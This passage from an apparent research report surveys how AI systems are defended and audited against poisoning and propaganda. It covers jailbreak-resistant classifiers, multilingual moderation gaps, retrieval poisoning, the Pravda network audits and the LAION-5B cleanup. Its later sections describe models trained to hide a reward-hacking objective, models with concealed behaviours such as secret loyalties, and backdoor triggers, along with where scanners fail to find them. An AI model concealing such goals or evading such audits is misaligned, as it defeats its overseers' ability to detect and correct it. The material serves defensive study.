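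In the final version, the cheap check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model produces anyway while writing. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of conversations to the exchange classifier, and software combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts tend to make different mistakes. The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

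| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing power is large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final version uses about 1 percent as much computing power as the model itself. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. The 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities at the oldest version's rate and one or two at the third version's, so finding just one could be partly luck. Anthropic's paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the third version,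 but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, the fall was about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent. The new rate is low, but the base-rate problem applies here too. If a service received 100 million requests a day and 100 came from people seeking weapons, it would refuse 50,000 at that rate, and at least 499 of every 500 refusals would be mistakes. However, a refusal only slightly inconveniences an honest user, and the harm from a successful request for weapons could be enormous.

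Nobody has shown that the method would work as well for scams or disinformation. Few honest users need instructions for making a nerve agent, so the classifiers can block them for everyone. But a request for a persuasive post about a supplement could come from a scammer or a shopkeeper. Developers also retrain classifiers on new attacks they observe, and *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can poison the classifiers through these updates.

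### An open moderation model

Anthropic's classifiers screen only its own models, so a clinic that runs an open model needs another filter. One option is Qwen3Guard, a moderation model that anyone can download. It covers a wide range of harmful content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation across cultures, reports that it covers 119 languages.

*SingGuard* (2026) includes a test of Qwen3Guard's version with 8 billion parameters on two multilingual sets of prompts. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

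F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 on a set of the same prompts in many languages, but only 0.52 on a collection of real toxic prompts. Outside English, several of the moderation models tested had high precision and low recall, meaning that what they flagged was usually harmful but they missed much of the harmful content. The paper's purpose is to present a competing model, which did best, so its choice of tests may not be neutral. But such a large difference for the same model suggests that a single benchmark score is a poor guide to how a filter will perform elsewhere.

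These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which come from determined attacks on one narrow subject. The scores also don't reflect that an attacker can download an open filter and practise in private until a text gets through, without an account that anyone could suspend. The clinic can make this harder by fine-tuning the filter on its own examples.

A low false-positive rate can be misleading too, because a filter that flags nothing produces no false positives. *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual comparison, therefore highlights low false-positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful text.

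### Neglected languages and missing context

Filters learn mostly from English examples or translations of them. In an experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, translating harmful prompts into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent.

More translated training data helps only if it is balanced between harmful and harmless examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released classifier trained, like Anthropic's, from a constitution, at first used translations of only the harmful examples. It learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Including both harmful and harmless examples in every language corrected this.

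English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The tests covered the models' own refusals, not separate filters, but the result is a good reason to measure each language instead of assuming a pattern. A clinic with many Somali-speaking patients would have to test its filter in Somali.

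Errors that depend on context are harder to fix with more data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also cites tests in 28 languages in which models acting as judges had trouble with subtle harm, such as biased remarks that contain no offensive word. A filter can also make the opposite mistake and flag a message that quotes a slur to report it. At the clinic, a question about the fatal dose of a drug might come from a worried parent, a pharmacist or a patient in danger. All three could use the same words, and a filter that examines only the words could not tell them apart.

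### Fluent falsehoods

Filters also miss well-written false text. In the tests on research agents, the best detector did little better than chance at telling planted snippets from real ones.

Published results for filters on retrieved passages often look much better than this. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, argue that many of the filters had learned to recognize a quirk in how researchers wrote the test attacks. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the quirk but kept the false claims, the share of poisoned passages that one published filter missed rose from 19 to 76 percent. Of the 21 published evaluations they reviewed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter used, so a reader could not tell how many good passages it would discard.

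A filter that usually ranks poisoned passages above clean ones can still fail if its threshold is set wrong. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter to detect poisoned medical texts. After one change to those texts, it still ranked a poisoned passage above a clean one about 95 percent of the time, but it missed 98.6 percent of the poisoned passages at its chosen threshold.

A filter could instead compare the passages and remove those that contradict the rest, which comes closer to checking whether they are true. In the same tests, this kind of filter wrongly removed 42 percent of clean passages and took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor. A contradiction doesn't prove that a passage is false, because honest sources often disagree and new findings can contradict old ones. Comparison also fails if planted passages outnumber the honest ones. The knowledge graph that Alber and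 colleagues proposed avoids that problem by checking claims against an outside record, but only for claims that the record covers.

*CleanBase* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning document stores, found that wrongly removing a document may do almost no harm when several documents contain the same information. If the clinic's filter discards one of ten leaflets on insulin, its chatbot can use the other nine. But an obscure compound may have only one reliable page, and if the filter discards it, the chatbot may be left with only the seller's page.

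## Audits of what chatbots say, and the case of Russian propaganda

A falsehood that gets past every filter can still show up in an audit of the chatbot's answers. Journalists and academics can run these audits without the developer's help, because they don't need access to the model, its training data or its search software. Much of their work has dealt with Russian propaganda, particularly a group of websites called the Pravda network.

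### The Pravda network

The Pravda network (the name is Russian for "truth") consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. Most sites target a country or a region of Ukraine, and others cover a theme such as NATO or Donald Trump. These details come from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 207 provably false claims on the network.

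The network publishes a lot but has few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found an average of 20,273 new articles every 48 hours and estimated the total for 2024 at 3.6 million. Its sample left out some of the busiest sites, so the true number was probably higher. Yet one of the network's main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT.

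### The grooming hypothesis

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project suggested that the network was writing for machines. It called the tactic *LLM grooming*, which means flooding the web with a point of view so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it. The term covers both data poisoning and retrieval poisoning.

The evidence that the operators meant to influence chatbots is circumstantial. Few publishers would keep producing thousands of articles a day for a thousand visitors a month. Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation, which also makes its pages easier for chatbots to find. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who fled to Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, calls the intent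 to shape chatbots' answers almost certain.

Each of these facts has another possible explanation. Ordinary publishers optimise their pages for search engines too. Dougan is best known for a different network of 167 fake local news sites, and his speech is better evidence of his own hopes than of TigerWeb's plans. The Pravda sites opened seven months before ChatGPT, so chatbots were probably not their original target, although they may have become one. The operators may simply want a large output to show their funders. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

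DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use to train models, contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but changing a model's answers about a war that millions of other pages describe is probably much harder.

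To test what a model had memorised, DFRLab also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open Meta model without chatbot training, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Models therefore do not necessarily memorise pages that Common Crawl has archived. The test could not show whether the model would memorise the Pravda network's articles, because its training data ended in December 2023, before most of them existed.

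### Why one audit found 33 percent and another 5

For its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its staff wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from a malign user who wanted false text, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

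Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published. They asked four chatbots 13 questions eight times each, half the time from Manchester and half from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims, three prompts each | 13 questions, asked eight times each |
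| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral, with a yes or no answer and a list of sources |
| What counted as false | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers with links to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it, which invites the chatbot to check. They also used no malign prompts, which made up a third of NewsGuard's. But wording can't explain the whole gap, since four of the chatbots NewsGuard tested also gave a false answer to a neutral question about whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an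 effigy of Trump.

Different scoring rules widened the gap further. NewsGuard counted an answer as false if it repeated a claim and added only that readers should be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it as false only if it confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's stricter rule makes sense for readers who skim. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules treat such answers as debunks.

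Their complaint about transparency is stronger. NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor the scores of individual chatbots. Its report also doesn't break down the 33 percent by type of prompt, so readers can't tell how many of the false answers were responses to honest questions and how many were responses to prompts meant to elicit them. Alyukov and colleagues published all 13 of their questions.

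The choice of chatbots and the date may have mattered too. NewsGuard included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi, while Alyukov and colleagues tested only ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, so the companies had had several weeks to correct those answers. NewsGuard's results also improved. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24 percent of the time, including non-answers. The comparable figure for March was 52 percent.

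Both samples are smaller than they look, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 links to the network, all from five pairings of a chatbot with a question. On three of the questions, Copilot linked to the network in every answer.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute these links to data voids. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no links. Links appeared when they asked about narrower claims on which reliable outlets had published little, such as the claim that NATO had mercenaries and instructors in Odesa. They argue that if grooming had worked, links would have appeared with every kind of question. They add that a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects, but the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin outlets publish.

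This is a good argument against the idea that the network has changed how chatbots describe the war in general, but a weaker one against retrieval poisoning, which works best in data voids. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. Data voids and grooming can both explain the same answer, since a void explains why the chatbot found a bad page and grooming may be why somebody wrote it.

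The evidence for data voids is also more about links to the Pravda network than about false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to the network. Copilot provided 28 of the 34 links, but Alyukov and colleagues found it no more likely than Grok to support a false claim. Only four answers in the study linked to the network to support a false claim, so most of the false answers have no visible connection to it. The researchers call their study preliminary and could not rule out that the chatbots had made up some of the false answers.

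### Larger audits

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier auditors overstated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions were about Kremlin narratives, less than 10 percent of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

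A large sample reduces the effect of chance, but the rate still depends on how the auditor chose the questions. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses disinformation risks, looked for subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and hardly anyone else did. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers, including answers that named the source and expressed doubt. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. These results are compatible with Greene and Shapiro's, since a chatbot can be reliable on the war as a whole but unreliable on a village that only Russian media have mentioned.

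The language in which people use a chatbot can matter as much as the subject they ask about. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), NewsGuard's audit in seven languages, also found failure rates above 50 percent in Russian and Chinese. Audits in English therefore probably understate the problem for people who use chatbots in Russian.

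The Latvian results do not fully support either side of the dispute. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions, so the network looks much less important than the publicity about it suggests. But the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where they should be rare if data voids were the cause. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way the assistants select sources, partly because the citations did not increase as the election approached. The answers were generally factual, so the figures measure exposure to state sources, not how often voters received false information.

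### NewsGuard's running totals

NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false claims in the news, from any country. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from August 2024 and August 2025. The table adds figures from other editions.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
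| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not given | Not given |

The share of false answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, and the share of debunks also rose. Chatbots had gained access to the web and stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, so the drop in non-answers explains only part of the increase.

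Some of the increase may also be noise. The rate went from 28 to 20 to 35 percent within three months in 2025, and the models probably did not change that much. NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit, and some sets are harder than others. NewsGuard (2025) blamed breaking news for some of the failures in June, when chatbots answered before accurate reports were available. A similar case occurred in October 2026, when a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct just after early voting began in Texas. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

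The lower rate in January 2026, from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), is therefore only weak evidence of improvement. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims again in May 2026, but its public summary does not include a rate, and readers have to fill in a form to request the full report.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells ratings of news sources and data on false claims, which AI companies could buy to fix the failures it reports. In May 2025 it offered people at AI companies a version of its audit that named the chatbots, while the public version kept them anonymous. This interest is a good reason to make the prompts and answers public so that others can check the scoring, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

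### The NPR test

In July 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested both chatbots and ordinary search engines (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). They took 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR collected the results from the search engines.

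The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Some of the contrast between alarming and reassuring audits comes from the headlines. NPR wrote in its headline that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard had recorded the same share of debunks in July 2025, with harder prompts, and reported it as a 25 percent "fail rate".

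To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if a user might never open it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. This is fairly strong evidence in the chatbots' favour, at least for questions in English about known propaganda.

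The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on only a few answers.

A Google spokesperson disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about context is partly fair for the three-quarters figure, since NPR gave no credit for partly correct answers. But a warning can come too late to help. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.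 NPR found that AI search summaries seldom gave even partly helpful answers like this one.

Google is right that the failure rate doesn't measure how likely an ordinary user is to receive a falsehood. But an audit limited to common questions would miss a false claim about an obscure supplement.

### Training or search

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, an auditor usually can't tell whether the claim came from training data or a web search. A link to a Pravda page suggests a search but doesn't prove that the answer depended on that page. A missing link is even weaker evidence, because a chatbot can search without citing what it finds. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to look for sources in the text of the answers.

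The Pravda network makes this harder because it copies its material from other outlets. A model could learn a claim from RT during training and later cite a Pravda page that repeats it. GDI tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The claims may have come from other sites or from training, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

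The falsehood may also come from the question itself, because a chatbot may accept a false claim in a leading question without having encountered it anywhere else. Auditors could check for this by including false claims that they had invented and nobody had published. If chatbots accepted these as often as the Kremlin's claims, the cause would be mainly their tendency to agree with users, not propaganda. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues included such a comparison.

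Dates can sometimes rule out training as the source of a false claim. NPR's questions in mid-July 2026 included a false claim that Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries that June, and a model whose training ended before June can't have learned it in training. For older claims, an auditor could ask the same questions with web search switched on and off. A falsehood that appears only with search on probably came from a page the chatbot found. If it appears both ways, it may have come from training or from the question, and the auditor would need the developer's records of what the model retrieved to learn more.

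### Corrected answers

Audits do lead to corrections. After NPR shared its results, Google said it had updated some of the responses, and the failed questions NPR had sent to Microsoft no longer produced an AI summary. These changes protect people who later ask the same questions. But Microsoft could have switched off summaries for those questions alone, so Bing may be no better at filtering out unreliable sources than before.

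An auditor would have to reword the original questions, translate them and ask about new claims from the same sources, because repeating the original questions would not reveal the difference. For example, if the clinic corrected its chatbot's answer about one supplement, she could ask about another product from the same seller.

She would also have to ask each question several times. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence of it, so a single correct answer after a complaint could be luck. Publishing a correction doesn't always change a chatbot's answers either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, received misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

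Alyukov and colleagues published their test questions, which lets other researchers repeat the audit but also lets developers correct the answers to those questions and nothing else. NewsGuard changes the claims it tests, which makes such narrow corrections harder but also makes rates difficult to compare between audits. An auditor could combine these approaches by keeping one set of questions secret and unchanged to measure progress, and using a second, new set in each audit, then publishing that set with all the answers.

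## Audits of datasets, models and developers

Auditors who only question a chatbot, as NewsGuard does, can't learn why it gave a false answer or whether it has a backdoor that their questions didn't trigger. To find out, they have to inspect the training data, the model, or the developer's safeguards and records. They need a copy of the data to inspect it, and inspecting the model works best with access to its parameters. They can inspect the developer's safeguards and records only if the company consents or a law compels it to give them access.

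### The audit of LAION-5B

The best-known audit of a training dataset concerned images, not text. The dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web, published by the nonprofit LAION. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on parts of it. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

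According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers worked mainly by comparing hashes, some of them perceptual, with those of known abuse images kept by child-protection organisations. Thiel also used classifiers to find suspected images that were not already known. The researchers did not view the images. The audit found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is about one validated image in every 5.8 million links.

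LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before the report came out. The complaint is reasonable, because an earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner.

For the new version, LAION compared its links and images with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and about 3,000 from Stanford. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 identified earlier. LAION didn't need to open any links because it already had a hash of every image. It had computed these hashes in early 2023 for a different purpose, after Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could replace the images at the listed links. LAION's filters also removed about 65 million entries as a precaution, or about 29,000 for every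 known match.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says it refutes higher estimates, but it is an upper limit only for images that somebody had already reported. The lists can't include an abuse image that no organisation has seen, and an exact hash misses a known image that someone has resized. Thiel did not rely entirely on lists, which may be why his count of suspected images was higher.

Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, remained easily accessible until the week of the reissue. Likewise, if a developer deletes the supplement seller's page from its text corpus, a model already trained on the page keeps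 whatever it learned.

Auditors of text also have no equivalent of the main tool that made the LAION audit possible, the hashes of specific illegal images that child-protection organisations have spent years collecting. Nobody keeps a comparable list of false claims about supplements, and rewording one sentence would prevent an exact match anyway.

### Searching a text corpus

Without a list, an auditor might read a random sample of the documents. If a corpus has N documents, k of them planted, and she reads n, her chance of seeing at least one planted document is:

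P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

The training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 3.2 billion documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor that made a model output gibberish. If OLMo 2's data contained that many, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a one in 1,300 chance of seeing any of them. For a 95 percent chance, she would have to read about 38 million, and she would still have to recognise a planted document as such.

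A search engine avoids this problem because it covers every document. Infini-gram, which indexes the OLMo data, sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so software can find all the occurrences of a phrase without reading the rest. An auditor could use it to find every passage that names a particular supplement, but only if she already suspected that supplement.

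Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, start from the model's answer instead, so the auditor doesn't have to choose the search terms. Their software works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data, and drops any that lie within a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens in the corpus, so long or unusual wording comes first.
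3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the user's question and the whole answer.

For an average answer of 458 tokens, the first three steps take about four and a half seconds. If the clinic's chatbot ran on OLMo 2 and repeated a sentence from the seller's page, staff could click the highlighted sentence, read the page and usually see its web address. They could then search for other pages from the same address.

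A match can suggest where an answer came from, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as its cause, since the model may have learned the same claim from many other pages with different wording. Many of the retrieved documents are also only loosely related to the answer. A language model acting as judge rated the top-ranked document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

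OLMoTrace's larger weakness is that it finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Chatbots normally paraphrase, which would probably make the sources of their false claims hard to trace for the same reason.

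Tracing also requires the complete training data. A company such as OpenAI could run this kind of software on its own corpus, but outsiders can't, because OpenAI doesn't publish the corpus. The best they can do is search Common Crawl, as DFRLab did for the Pravda network. That shows which pages a developer could have collected, but not which ones it kept. Searching training data also doesn't reveal anything about a page that the chatbot looked up just before answering.

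### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much auditors' access affects an audit. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in reward models. The model learned about these errors from invented documents the researchers had added to its training data. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI's researchers also used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o.

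This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the data helped, because the team that failed had neither the data nor the parameters. The training data was also unusually informative, since the invented documents described the errors openly and a team that found them could work out what the model had learned. A seller's page about a supplement, written to influence a chatbot, wouldn't disclose that purpose.

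The game had only four teams and one model, too few to measure how reliably an audit works, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself, inventing citations or having a secret loyalty to a country. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, without access to the training data. At the end of each audit, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

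The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having an auxiliary model write many different plain-text openings, outside the usual chat format, for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored or misread.

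The tools' success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. When it had learned from documents describing the behaviour, the best tool found it in more than 80 percent of runs. The tools helped much less when the model had learned from examples, and most of the benefit disappeared once the researchers had trained the model more thoroughly not to reveal the behaviour. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually consists of examples, so the lower figures are more relevant to the clinic. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a harmless model. Because the auditor had ten guesses, it could make several false reports about the same model.

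### Scanning models for backdoors

Backdoors are harder to find than general harmful behaviour. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without needing to know the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which relies on the finding that poisoned models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones and will often output the poisoned examples.

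The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn and has it continue, 510 times, with different settings for randomness. It then looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the results, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It adds each candidate string to a few simple questions and checks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the question.
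- Its next words become more predictable.
- Its answer differs from the one it gives without the string.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough. The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one often works.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

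Those are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even zero false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 percent. A clinic that scans two models before choosing one could tolerate that rate, but a website that hosts thousands could not, for the same reason that filters work poorly when poisoned data is rare.

The scanner also depends on a rough description of the harm, although its search for the trigger doesn't. To decide whether a model was poisoned, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score that rises when answers to different questions become alike and another that counts security flaws in code. Both might miss a backdoor that recommends a supplement in different wording each time, and detecting it would then require a new score. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly studied fixed triggers and that an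 attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner requires the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers, and recommends it as one defence among several.

A backdoored model may not memorise the poison, either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's approach on a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity resembles the suspect's, then give both models a wider set of prompts. Because the ordinary prompts don't include the trigger,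 the clean model doesn't learn to imitate the suspect's response to it, and the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger.

The method ranks 518 groups of prompts, which a person then reads from the top. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. One backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, which has no fixed wording for a scanner to extract. The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers made sure the prompts included a few groups close to the triggers. They expected any large collection to include such groups, but this is less certain when the trigger involves an obscure supplement than when it involves Harry Potter.

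The largest test of trigger-hunting, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It used roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the auditor has the parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens separately to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced that behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods never found the trigger because they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead.

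Even the 14 successes overstate how well the method would work in a real audit, because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates. A real auditor could not be sure it was there. In one of the models, 97 percent of random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. They argue that a model which almost anything can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. Finding this out is useful to a clinic, which should reject such a model whether or not anyone poisoned it.

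Some backdoors are triggered by a subject or meaning rather than a particular word. ToxScreen includes models that turn negative whenever a certain famous person comes up. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection because searching through tokens won't reveal it unless the auditor already suspects that person. A chatbot that praises one product whenever a patient mentions diabetes would have a similar backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple test models but failed with more realistic ones.

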